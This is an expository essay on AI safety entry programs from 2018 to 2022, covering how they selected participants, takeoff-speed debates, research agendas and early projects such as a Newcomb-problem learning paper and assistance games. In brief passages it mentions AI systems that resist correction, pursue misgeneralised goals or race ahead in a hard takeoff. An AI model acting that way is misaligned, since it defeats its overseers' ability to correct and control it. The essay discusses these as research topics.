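# Entry Programs for New AI Safety Researchers, 2018–2022: Whom They Admitted and What They Taught

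## The programs and the disagreement about how fast AI would advance

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, especially systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. Around 2018, much of it concerned systems that did not yet exist. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) surveyed the work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. They found a handful of organisations whose lists of open problems overlapped a fair amount. The shared problems included how to give an AGI the right goals, whether it would cooperate when people tried to fix a mistake in its design, and how it could learn without making a fatal error. They found little consensus on whether or when AGI would arrive, or on what would follow.

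AI safety was a tiny field in 2018. In *How much funding and researchers were in AI and AI safety in 2018?*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one contributor reported counting 37 researchers with a safety focus that September, plus the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the mathematics of safe AI. Another 38 people spent part of their time on safety. Someone else in the thread guessed that 10,000 people worked on making AI more capable, give or take a factor of ten. Such counts depend a lot on who makes them. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety by 2025, but its author says the figures for early years are too high because the model uses each organisation's current staff count for every year since it opened.

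Few universities had a place for such work. Everitt and colleagues mentioned a Stanford course on AI safety and an MIT course on AGI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016 to study how machines can learn what people want. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) recommended giving it $5,555,550 over five years because an academic centre would help establish the field and make it easier for researchers to enter. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI* counts it among the few academic centres that work solely on the safety of advanced AI, and values it for lending legitimacy to a controversial subject. The controversy probably explains much of the shortage of posts, since a department that hired in this area was taking a risk on a problem many of its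 members thought speculative.

Supervisors were even scarcer. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the non-academic side of the field as short of people able to guide and train juniors, and presented academia's supply of senior researchers as an advantage. A reader replied that these researchers might not have anything useful to say about safety, and that most people doing safety research in academia had advisers with little insight into the long-term problem. The post also reported that a mailing list for people interested in AI safety had 400 members, almost all junior, while its author knew of 37 full-time researchers among those who had posted on the field's main technical forum since late 2018.

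### Four programs outside the degree system

The founders of AI Safety Camp were responding to this shortage. Their proposal, McGrath, Pasek and colleagues' *AI Safety Research Camp* (2018), described a camp meant to turn interested people into active researchers while using very little expert time. An adviser would spend one or two sessions of several hours helping a team choose its question, and about as much time again commenting on the draft. They also presented the camp as a way for people to find out whether research suited them without spending years on a master's or PhD, though they did not think it could fully replace either.

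AGI Safety Fundamentals dealt with an earlier difficulty, which was finding out who was studying what, and why. Before the program existed, a newcomer could spend months or years piecing this together from scattered blog posts. Both programs drew organisers from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good. Entry programs are courses, camps, internships or fellowships meant to prepare newcomers to work on AI safety. The other two, CHAI's internships and SERI MATS (a mentorship scheme for alignment theory), put people directly under researchers.

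| Program | First year | Host | Format | Length | Pay | Typical cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | 2018 | Independent organisers | Small teams online, then a camp in person | Several months part-time, then about two weeks | Lodging and meals; travel help for people on low incomes | About 20 planned, in teams of 3–5 |
| CHAI internship | By 2018 | CHAI, UC Berkeley | Research with a mentor in the lab | A summer, sometimes longer | Stipend | Small |
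| AGI Safety Fundamentals | 2021 | Effective Altruism Cambridge | Weekly online discussion of set readings, in groups of about five | Seven weeks, then an optional four-week project | None for participants | 168 in summer 2021 |
| SERI MATS | 2021–22 | Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | Study and research under a mentor | Several months, in stages | Stipend | A handful at first, later dozens |

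The camp's entries give the plan for its first year. CHAI's size is unclear because, as a member of the centre remarked in the 2018 thread, most people would not know how many interns it took. The same person estimated that its whole Berkeley branch was equivalent to 8 to 11 alignment researchers.

These programs also supplied participants to one another. The camp's founders named a CHAI internship among the places a participant might go next, and the Cambridge organisers saw SERI MATS as the kind of step that should follow their course. One person could attend two or three of the programs, which makes it harder to tell how any single one affected them.

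### Two pictures of takeoff

Newcomers encountered a decade-old argument about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

One view of how fast AI would advance goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so its successors would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed it as a question about returns, meaning how much further improvement an AI gets from the thought it spends on improving its own thinking.

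Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction to explain why the disagreement mattered. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes, slowly enough to control, because a small share of its neutrons arrived late. If all of them had been released immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same *k*. By analogy, an AI's self-improvement would fizzle if each improvement led, on average, to less than one further improvement of the same size. If each led to slightly more than one, the AI would speed up the world economy gradually. If each led to many more, and quickly, the first AI to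 reach that point could race ahead of everyone, which is known as "hard takeoff".

An earlier post, Yudkowsky's *Hard takeoff* (2008), puts the reasoning into two equations. If a constant outside force improves an ability *y*, then *y = mt*, a straight line. If the ability improves itself, then *dy/dt = my*, which has the solution *y = e^(mt)* and grows like compound interest. Yudkowsky concluded that such a loop should either stall or accelerate out of control, since only a very exact law of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace people could follow. A reader objected that *m* can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish slow growth from fast. That seems right about the equation, but Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect jumps. An AI might suddenly get far more computing power or become able to do AI theory, and a fairly modest change in brains seems to separate chimpanzees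 from people.

Discontinuous takeoff, then, is the view that AI ability jumps abruptly, for example through self-improvement, with little warning from earlier systems.

Gradual takeoff is the view that AI's effects grow continuously, so that weaker but already transformative systems come before the most powerful ones. Its standard statement is Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would change the world almost as much. He concluded that somebody will build the worse version first, so the most powerful AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

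The two sides disagree about the second premise. Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas engineers will select their half-finished AI for usefulness. In a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replied that a precursor with 95% of the technology often has far less than 10% of the impact, and asked where the earlier company was that had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. Neither argument settles much about AI by itself, because each man was choosing the part of history he thought AI would resemble.

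The vocabulary also caused confusion. Christiano called his view "slow takeoff", but Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, and Christiano meant something faster. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people would predictably misread the word as a forecast that powerful AI was far away. "Gradual" and "discontinuous" avoid this problem if readers remember that a gradual takeoff can still be fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* says that a discontinuity requires a switch to a new mode of growth, whereas a single smooth curve can be steep enough to count as fast.

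### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano offered a test for telling afterwards whether a takeoff was slow or fast. A takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins, because any year in which output doubles also lies inside a four-year stretch in which it doubles.

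Here are three invented paths for world output, each starting at 100.

| End of year | Long climb | Jump | Short climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 103 | 103 | 103 |
| 2 | 113 | 106 | 106 |
| 3 | 136 | 109 | 127 |
| 4 | 177 | 113 | 204 |
| 5 | 247 | 116 | 407 |
| 6 | 396 | 119 | |
| 7 | 792 | 239 | |

In the long climb, annual growth rises from 3% through 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 60% to 100%. Output more than doubles between the ends of years 1 and 5, and the first one-year doubling comes in year 7, so this is a gradual takeoff. In the jump, output grows 3% a year for six years and then doubles in one year. It grows by at most about 13% over any four-year period before that doubling, so the test classifies the jump as discontinuous. In the short climb, only two years of unusual growth, at 20% and 60%, come between ordinary growth and a one-year doubling, but the test still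 classifies it as gradual.

A commenter under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* used a simple model to estimate how fast AI would have to grow for total output to double in one year without first doubling over four years. The model assumes that AI substitutes perfectly for human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output is 1 and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling happens when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Over the four years before that, AI output grew from almost nothing to 1, which together with ordinary human growth is already a doubling. If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the total first doubles in a year when AI output goes from 0.125 to 1.25. Before that year, AI had added only an eighth to the economy, too little for an earlier four-year doubling. The dividing line in this model is therefore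 roughly a tripling of AI output per year.

The test's general form has rarely failed in the past. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

Yudkowsky was willing to argue for the opposite result, as long as an AI that consumed the solar system within days counted as the one-year doubling. He expected output to grow about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. But he thought output was a poor measure of AI progress, because an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little to the economy if approval takes up the rest of the time. This objection has some merit, since AI ability could rise smoothly while regulation kept output flat, and the test would then show a jump.

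### Prosaic alignment and agent foundations

The same people also disagreed about what to study. Prosaic alignment is work on getting advanced AI to pursue what people want, on the assumption that it will be built with methods much like today's machine learning. Christiano set out the idea in November 2016. He had in mind an AGI that could match human behaviour but would require no qualitatively new insight into how intelligence works. Developers would probably train it by rewarding good results. He put the chance of such an AGI only at more than 10%, but thought aligning it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, because researchers could start without waiting for a discovery and any AGI people did build would likely share many of the same techniques.

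Agent foundations is mathematical research, done mainly at MIRI, on what reasoning, goals and agency are, without assuming a particular way of building AI. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explain the aim with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play it, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but engineers could see from the description what their shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for intelligence in general. They pointed out that the standard mathematical theory of learning places the learner outside the world it observes, whereas a real machine is part of that world. MIRI adopted the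 name "agent foundations" in 2016, in an update to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), to distinguish this work from a second agenda it was starting in parallel.

Some at MIRI thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that nobody had an argument for this that was nearly rigorous enough to justify giving up. Prosaic alignment, which concerns the methods that will produce powerful AI, is a separate idea from gradual takeoff, which concerns the path AI's effects will take.

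### Selection and teaching

If graduates of an entry program expect gradual takeoff more often than other researchers do, the program may have changed their minds, or it may have attracted people who already thought so. The first is a teaching effect, a change in a participant's beliefs, skills or career that the program caused. The second is a selection effect, a difference between graduates and other people that comes from who applied, got in or stayed.

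Selection begins before anyone reads an application. People first have to hear of the program, and organisers who advertise on AI safety mailing lists mostly reach people who already know the arguments. Applicants to the first camp also had to be free to spend eleven days on Gran Canaria. Selection continues after admission. Organisers or mentors match people to projects, which often settles the research agenda a newcomer will work on for the following months, and some participants later leave.

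That last stage can badly distort survey results. Suppose 100 people start a course and 60 of them expect gradual takeoff. If 20 of the other 40 drop out, the share rises to 60 out of 80, or 75%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Surveying the same people at the start and end avoids this error, but it cannot show that the course caused any remaining change, since people also read the news. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give better evidence.

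Matching applicants with mentors makes it hard for an outsider to tell selection from teaching. When a mentor picks an applicant who already likes agent foundations, that is selection, and the months of joint work afterwards are teaching, but the outsider sees only that one more person is working on agent foundations.

Whom did each program admit, and what did those people already believe? Which research agendas did the program present to them as normal? Did the programs favour the view that AI would advance gradually rather than in a sudden jump? If their graduates leaned that way, had the programs persuaded them or admitted people who already held that view? Should a program with few places give them to the strongest technical applicants or to those who best understand the risk?

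## AI Safety Camp: recruiting people who were already convinced

*The first AI Safety Camp & onwards* (2018), written by Linda Linsefors and a fellow organiser, traces the camp to an effective altruism conference in London in November 2017. Linsefors, a physicist, went there hoping to meet AI safety researchers to work with, and formed a vague plan to rent a venue and invite others to try doing research together. Tom McGrath, a mathematics PhD student, overheard her talking about the plan and wanted to explore it further. She then met Remmelt Ellen, who managed operations for Effective Altruism Netherlands, and they set up a Facebook group with a form for anyone interested. Two more organisers found the group, and the core team was complete within a week.

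The camp's first audience was the organisers' own circle and people one or two steps outside it. This suited the organisers, who wanted people "already on board with the general ideas" who lacked research practice or collaborators. They thought winning over researchers from neighbouring fields was a very different project that would combine poorly with the camp.

The organisers had planned a small trial in a twelve-person apartment on Gran Canaria in April 2018, followed by a full camp in July. But 32 people applied, most of them with strong applications, so the organisers booked a whole hostel and ran the full camp three months early. They invited every applicant to an interview and accepted 25 (78%), of whom four could not come.

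The organisers rejected so few applicants that their choices can't have changed the mix of opinions very much. Suppose that 16 of the 32 applicants expected gradual takeoff, and that all seven rejections fell on the other 16. The share expecting gradual takeoff would rise from 50% among applicants to 64% among those accepted. If the four people who dropped out also all came from the other 16, it would reach 76%. These assumptions are deliberately extreme, and there is no sign that the interviewers asked about takeoff. There is no similar limit on how much the 32 applicants could have differed from people who never heard of the camp, or who heard of it and didn't apply.

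A former participant made much the same point years later, in a discussion of Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024). The participant remembered an admission rate of about 80% and thought the camp could accept so many only because applicants in those days were self-selected for seriousness.

The interviews don't seem to have been very probing, at least at the second camp, held in Czechia that October. Of the 21 participants who filled in a feedback form, one recalled no technical questions. Another doubted that the interview had shown any more about applicants' skills than their CVs did, and suggested a work test. A third found the conversation too unstructured for comparing candidates, though someone else thought the selection process must be working to some extent, given the people the organisers had picked.

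"The general ideas" were presumably that advanced AI could be dangerous and that alignment research was worth doing. A person could believe both and expect either kind of takeoff. The founders' proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp*, mentions takeoff only in Ellen's biography, which lists an interest in how AI agents might negotiate for people and interest groups in "sub-exponential takeoff scenarios". This was one organiser's side interest, so it is weak evidence that the camp held a position on takeoff.

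### Backgrounds

The organisers published no breakdown of the participants' degrees or jobs, but their own backgrounds are better documented. Several had technical training and had come to AI safety from other fields. Linsefors had a doctorate in loop quantum gravity, an attempt to reconcile gravity with quantum theory, and had been studying AI and AI safety online for about a year. McGrath worked on statistical models of animal behaviour. Nandi Schoots had a research master's in pure mathematics and a job as a data scientist, and David Kristoffersson had led a project of 30 software engineers at Ericsson.

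Some participants probably resembled the organisers, since Linsefors, McGrath and Karol Kubicki, who helped arrange the venue, all did research in the camp's teams. But organisers are a poor sample of those who attend a camp, because they had enough initiative to start one. Linsefors and her co-author mention only that many of the other participants were already junior researchers or had decided on their careers before they arrived.

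The camp's funders came from the same small community. It cost €11,572, or about €550 for each of 21 participants, excluding some items the organisers paid for themselves. Lotta and Claes Linsefors gave €4,000, Greg Colbourn, who was planning a free hotel for effective altruists, gave €3,430, MIRI gave €3,223 and the Centre for Effective Altruism gave €2,961. Soon afterwards, Paul Christiano funded one of the teams to continue its work. MIRI was the institutional home of agent foundations, and Christiano was the best-known defender of prosaic alignment and gradual takeoff, so their support is slight evidence that neither side controlled the camp.

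### Choosing topics by popularity

The camp had no teachers or syllabus. The organisers named four areas: agent foundations, machine learning safety, policy and strategy, and human values. Participants wrote down what they wanted to work on, discussed their ideas in a series of calls, and formed five teams around the most popular ones. Each team had about six weeks online to read, divide up the work and perhaps write a proposal, before ten days together on the island.

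Applicants had to find a team to keep their place, which left them uncertain. In principle this was a second round of selection, by topic, since anyone with an unpopular idea had to join another team or stay at home. The organisers don't report that anyone lost a place this way. At the second camp, though, one participant complained that the voting had left out some of the more important topics, and participants rated topic generation 3.19 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.48 for the research sprint.

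Senior researchers had less influence than the founders had planned. Many replied slowly to the organisers' requests for advice. Waiting until the topics were settled risked getting answers too late, but writing earlier meant asking people who specialised in something else. Some teams got comments from established researchers, including Victoria Krakovna, Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans, but participants at the first camp learned mostly from one another.

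The founders gave applicants one strong hint about what a good project looked like. Their proposal imagines a successful team that codes ways of making an AI safely interruptible, tests them in DeepMind's "AI safety gridworlds" and gets a paper into a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. The gridworlds are tiny simulated worlds for reinforcement learning, the kind of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and reward. The agent receives a reward, while a second score, hidden from it, measures whether it behaved as the designers intended.

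### What the first teams produced

One of the five teams did choose the gridworlds and worked on side effects, the damage an agent does while pursuing its goal because its reward doesn't penalize that damage. The team wrote a blog post and prepared its code for inclusion in DeepMind's public collection.

The agent foundations team, which called itself "Safe AF", worked on a question from decision theory, the study of rational choice. Its results eventually appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, as *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues. The title refers to Newcomb's problem, in which you face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque one, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. Someone who can predict your policy has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if you would take only that box, and nothing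 otherwise.

In the team's version the agent may choose at random, and *p* is its probability of taking one box. Taking one box pays 10*p* on average, in arbitrary units, and taking both pays 5 + 10*p*. Whatever *p* is, taking both looks better by 5. But the agent's overall average is

*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (5 + 10*p*) = 5 + 5*p*,

which is highest when the agent always takes one box. A standard learning program estimates what each action has been paying and shifts toward the better one. Here it drifts toward taking both boxes and earns 5, when a fixed policy of taking one would have earned 10.

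Bell and colleagues proved more generally that if such a program explores enough, estimates its rewards accurately in the long run and settles on a policy, then every action it still takes must be a best action *given that policy*. Philosophers call such a policy "ratifiable". In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is the bad one. In some other problems, a ratifiable policy exists but common learning programs can never settle on it, so they never settle on any policy.

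The paper's everyday example is a driverless car. Careful driving may look excellent in a trial where other drivers don't know what the car will do. Once drivers learn that cars of this type are always careful, they cut in front of the cars, and careful driving does worse than the trial suggested.

The organisers wanted at least three draft papers that the research community found promising, and at least three participants with funding or a research post within a year. They met the goal for participants in less than a month, because Christiano gave a grant to the team studying bounded rationality (how agents with limited time and computing power should reason). They probably missed the goal for papers. The known products of that camp are the NeurIPS paper, the gridworld code and about a quarter of the work on a later essay about strategy, although there may be unpublished drafts.

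At least two of 21 participants changed their career plans toward AI safety, and eight more reported greater motivation or confidence in doing research. Two career changes is roughly what one would expect if most of the others had already decided to work on AI safety, though it sounds low for a program meant to produce researchers.

### Incremental, tractable or prosaic?

In their proposal, the founders expected most projects to be tractable in a short time, close to current work and easy to split among several people. They acknowledged that this would favour extending earlier research over finding new approaches. They defended this bias by arguing that the camp was partly meant to produce researchers who could take bigger risks later, and that the "future work" sections of published safety papers contained plenty of interesting questions that met all three conditions.

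The first camp suggests that incremental work doesn't have to be prosaic. If it did, starting newcomers on incremental projects could also steer their later research, because a first project often sets the direction of the second. The gridworld project fits the founders' description almost perfectly, and it is prosaic in that it assumes agents trained much like existing ones. The Newcomb project was also incremental, applying long-established learning algorithms to a concept that philosophers had discussed for decades. Calling it pure agent foundations would be a little misleading, since its theorems are about learning methods that people actually use. The two approaches were easier to combine in a small project than their advocates' arguments would suggest.

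The gridworld team had something to show within weeks. The Newcomb team took much longer. It was still writing when its members left the island, finished a version in late 2020, and reached the conference in December 2021, more than three and a half years after the camp. A ten-day sprint can start theoretical work but will seldom finish it, so a newcomer who needs a result for the next application has a reason to prefer projects like the gridworld one.

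Requiring projects to be easy to split probably also favours machine learning. Four people can each program a remedy for the same gridworld more easily than they can divide the proof of a theorem. At the second camp, one participant found it hard to do mathematics over the internet. Another thought that being in the same place helped a team agree on its question but did little for the work that followed, and guessed that programming would be different. Someone working on strategy reported that advisers in that area were especially hard to find.

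An independent alignment researcher who interviewed a sample of participants and mentors in 2022 came to a similar view. The researcher argued that a fixed, fairly short program suits projects that look more like engineering and discourages the undirected exploration that conceptual work requires. Adam Shimi, who had been on a team at the fourth camp studying what it means for a system to have goals, later started Refine, a separate program for conceptual research. The researcher took this as a sign of the gap the camp had left.

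The interviewer also changed their mind about the camp's purpose. Before the conversations, they attributed 35% of its value to signalling (giving people something to show employers), 25% to the research itself and 15% to learning. Afterwards, they attributed 35% to testing whether research suited a person, 30% to signalling and 15% to the research. Mentors mattered surprisingly little unless they put in many hours. These percentages are impressions, but the interviewer had no stake in the camp. The camp's coordinator thanked the interviewer for the care taken, but objected to the picture of a machine converting money and interested people into useful research. Another organiser, who came across the critique much later, said it matched their own view of the camp.

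Later camps still had theoretical projects. Of the eight second-camp teams with known results, three wrote reinforcement learning software, and the others worked on human values, AI that accepts correction, or policy. A team at the third camp studied agents that are part of the world they act in, a central theme of agent foundations, and one at the sixth studied why evolved and trained systems divide into modules. A team at the fifth camp showed experimentally that a trained agent can keep its skills in a new setting while pursuing the wrong goal, a failure that theorists had been predicting without a clear example. Counts based on known results leave out teams that produced nothing. Open-ended theory projects are the most likely to produce nothing, so the true share of theoretical projects may have been higher.

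This evidence suggests a bias toward work that could be finished, which led to a mild lean toward machine learning. I would be wary of inferring anything about takeoff from it.

### From participants' ideas to research leads' projects

Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, made the most systematic attempt to measure the camp's effect on careers. The organisers commissioned the assessment, and Arb's directors were alumni of the camp, a conflict of interest that Holton and Yagudin disclosed. They focused on the fourth to sixth camps, which were online. They thought the earlier camps had probably drawn a more heavily selected group, because AI safety was then more obscure and people had to travel.

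Holton and Yagudin studied 101 participants, of whom 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but published something afterwards, not counting the camp project. Excluding those with earlier research experience in related fields left eight, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed course. In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research, and another eight described it as a nudge in a direction they were already taking. If no nonrespondents had changed course, the rate would be four in 249, or 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin estimated the rate at 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

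Even that range is uncertain without a comparison group. People early in a research career tend to publish more over time whether or not they attend a camp, and those who apply to one are presumably trying to. Still, the estimate is modest, and it is consistent with the two changed careers among the first camp's 21 people. Both figures suggest that the camp mostly helped people pursue a career they had already chosen.

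The camp also changed how it formed teams. By 2022 project ideas came from mentors instead of participants, and by 2023 a "research lead" headed each of the fourteen teams. *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* describes the yearly cycle that followed. Prospective leads propose projects in September, the organisers help improve them in October, team applications open in November, and the leads interview applicants and choose their teams in December. The organisers now mainly judge projects and leave the choice of people to the leads, somewhat as SERI MATS leaves it to mentors. An organiser commenting on Holton and Yagudin's assessment said that the camp sets a much lower bar for leads than SERI MATS does for mentors, which lets it run many more projects, with some leads learning on the job.

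This reversed the order of 2018, when participants got into the camp and then argued about what to study. Later applicants chose from a list that others had written. The range of research on offer came to depend on who volunteered to lead and what the organisers approved. *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, an appeal from around the time of the ninth camp, advertises 29 projects and a special area for "Pause AI" work. Four projects aimed to restrict corporate AI development, and the organisers hoped to have fifteen such projects at the next camp. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025) has a section for projects on stopping or pausing AI, including one to help the campaign group PauseAI grow. Nobody at the first camp seems to have worked on anything similar.

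The camp remained short of money. A LessWrong post from January 2024 warned that the ninth camp, then under way, might be the last, and the title of another from January 2025 expressed the hope of not having to post that warning again. The eleventh camp nevertheless ran online from January to April 2026. In its appeal for that edition, AI Safety Camp told donors that $70,000 would pay for a third organiser and 35 projects instead of 25, and that $300,000 would cover stipends for 40 projects, at $1,500 for each lead and $1,000 for each team member.

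The organisers have since sought funds for a twelfth camp. AI Safety Camp describes its newcomers as increasingly early-career professionals testing whether the field suits them, from backgrounds such as law and hardware design and from places such as India. The camp now reaches a wider range of people than a Facebook group did in 2017, but still only those who go looking. One organiser remarked in the discussion of Arb's assessment that participants have obviously heard of AI safety, or they would not have found the camp, but beyond that they are "all over the place".

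## CHAI internships: selecting for technical ability within a university lab

CHAI asked internship applicants for academic evidence, whereas AI Safety Camp's organisers interviewed everyone who applied to their first camp. CHAI's first interns arrived in 2017. In an early joint call, *CHCAI MIRI research internship in AI safety*, CHAI and MIRI asked applicants for a CV, a piece of technical writing and a research proposal of one or two pages. (CHCAI was an older abbreviation of the centre's name.) They expected most successful applicants to have a PhD or be working on one. Undergraduates and master's students had to be exceptional, as shown by publications or projects. Supervisors would advise on the research but not teach the material.

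Later calls required less. In the December 2019 call, *CHAI Internship applications are due by 12/15*, CHAI's assistant director, martinfukui (2019), invited any undergraduate or graduate student interested in technical AI safety research to apply, and asked readers to tell others because CHAI relied partly on word of mouth. The next year's call was more specific, requiring a background in mathematics and computer science and calling machine learning research experience "strongly advantageous but not required" (CHAI, 2020). It was open to students at any level and to professional software engineers. Applicants also had to want to move into "provably beneficial AI research", CHAI's name for work on AI systems that could be proved to serve people's interests.

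That last condition concerns motivation, which CHAI selected for partly through where it advertised. The assistant director also posted the 2020 call, *CHAI Internship Application* (martinfukui, 2020), on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers.

By late 2023 the requirements in mathematics, computer science and machine learning had not changed, but CHAI now asked for an interest in "technical AI safety research" in general. Staff first assessed applicants' motivation, research potential, grades and experience, then gave a programming test. Finally, individual mentors interviewed the applicants they might want to work with. Rachum (2024), in *Research update*, described going through this process a year later. Rachum chose the hardest of three tests, prepared for a week, thought it had gone badly and withdrew. Three days later CHAI wrote that the score was a pass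 and that a mentor was interested. For 2026, according to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, applicants could come from machine learning, computer science, mathematics or related fields, and research experience was still helpful but optional. An AI wrote that listing's summary, so the slightly broader wording may not reflect a change in the requirements.

CHAI did not require research experience, but applicants without it may have had almost no chance if enough others had it. Outsiders can't tell, because CHAI appears never to have published how many people applied in any year or what share it accepted. Its funding gives a rough idea of the program's size. Good Ventures reports a grant of $500,000 over two years, made after February 2022, for CHAI interns' stipends, software and computing. In 2023, CHAI was paying interns in Berkeley $5,000 a month. If the whole grant had gone on stipends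 at that rate, it would have covered at most 33 three-month internships or 25 four-month ones. These figures don't show how many people wanted a place.

CHAI's interest in credentials is consistent with its aim of persuading mainstream AI researchers. Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, explained that the centre sent most of its papers to the most selective mainstream conferences because it wanted its approach to become normal throughout AI, not only in a "small and cloistered AI safety community". Interns who couldn't help with such papers would have been of limited use for this purpose.

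The interns also needed publications. Adam Gleave, a CHAI doctoral student who mentored many of them, told newcomers that publications and recommendation letters largely decide who gets into a leading PhD program. In *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, Gleave (2020) thought AI Safety Camp's mentors were often not in a good position to write such letters. CHAI interns were supervised more closely, but Gleave warned that the internship could still prepare them less well for a PhD than an ordinary machine learning internship, because safety mentors were scarce and safety papers could be harder to publish.

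### The 2021 cohort

CHAI's early cohorts were small. CHAI's *Congratulations to Our 2017/2018 Intern Cohort!* (2019) lists nine people from two years, and eight came in the summer of 2020. In May 2021, CHAI announced its largest cohort so far, with thirteen interns, two "collaborators" and a visiting doctoral student, Antoni Lorente (CHAI, 2021). CHAI's graduate students mentored all sixteen online.

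| Where they studied | People | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6 | Cambridge (3), Oxford (2), King's College London |
| United States | 4 | Berkeley, Cornell, MIT, Yale |
| Germany | 2 | RWTH Aachen, Technical University of Munich |
| Australia | 1 | Melbourne |
| Hong Kong | 1 | University of Hong Kong |
| Netherlands | 1 | Amsterdam |
| Switzerland | 1 | ETH Zürich |

Lorente also belonged to the Autonomous University of Barcelona. Twelve of the sixteen studied outside the United States, and only one studied at Berkeley. Nearly a third came from Oxford or Cambridge. Remote work probably made it easier for people abroad to take part, since nobody needed a visa.

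The biographies on CHAI's *Our People* list some of the interns' credentials. Yawen Duan had published two papers at major computer vision conferences. Joar Skalse had graduated top of the year at Oxford. Rafael Albert had a journal paper in mathematical logic, which suggests that CHAI accepted strong mathematicians whose research was outside machine learning.

The biographies give a little evidence of what these people believed, unlike the list of universities. Five of the sixteen mention effective altruism, and none mentions takeoff. Duan had directed effective altruism's Hong Kong group and Albert a local chapter in Germany, Lauro Langosco had helped organise the Zürich group, Thomas Woodside helped lead the one at Yale, and Erik Jenner expressed enthusiasm for it. The true number may be higher, since someone could easily leave this out of a short professional profile. Even five is a high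 share for students of mathematics and computer science, so CHAI's process was drawing on the AI safety community as well as on technical talent.

### Assistance games

CHAI's research began from a criticism of what Russell calls the "standard model" of building AI, in which the designer gives a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. For example, social media companies built recommendation systems to maximise engagement, and Russell thinks this pushed people toward extremes. He proposed three principles instead: the machine's purpose is to help people get the future they prefer, it is uncertain what they prefer, and it treats what they do as evidence of those preferences.

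An assistance game is a formal model of this idea, in which a machine helps a person whose preferences it must learn. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the original version. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning means watching someone act and inferring which rewards would explain their behaviour. In the cooperative version (CIRL), the person and the robot play a game together, and both receive the *person's* reward.

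*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) writes the game as a list of ingredients:

⟨*S*, {*A*ᴴ, *A*ᴿ}, *T*, {Θ, *r*}, *P*₀, γ⟩

*S* is the set of possible states of the world, and *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot. *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ) is the probability that the world moves to state *s*′ when the two act in state *s*. Θ is the set of objectives the person might have, and *r*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) is the reward if the real objective is θ. *P*₀ gives the initial probabilities of each state and objective. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The person knows θ and the robot doesn't, but both act to make the same quantity as large as possible:

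E[ Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ᴴₜ, *a*ᴿₜ; θ) ],

the expected total of discounted rewards over the steps *t* of the game.

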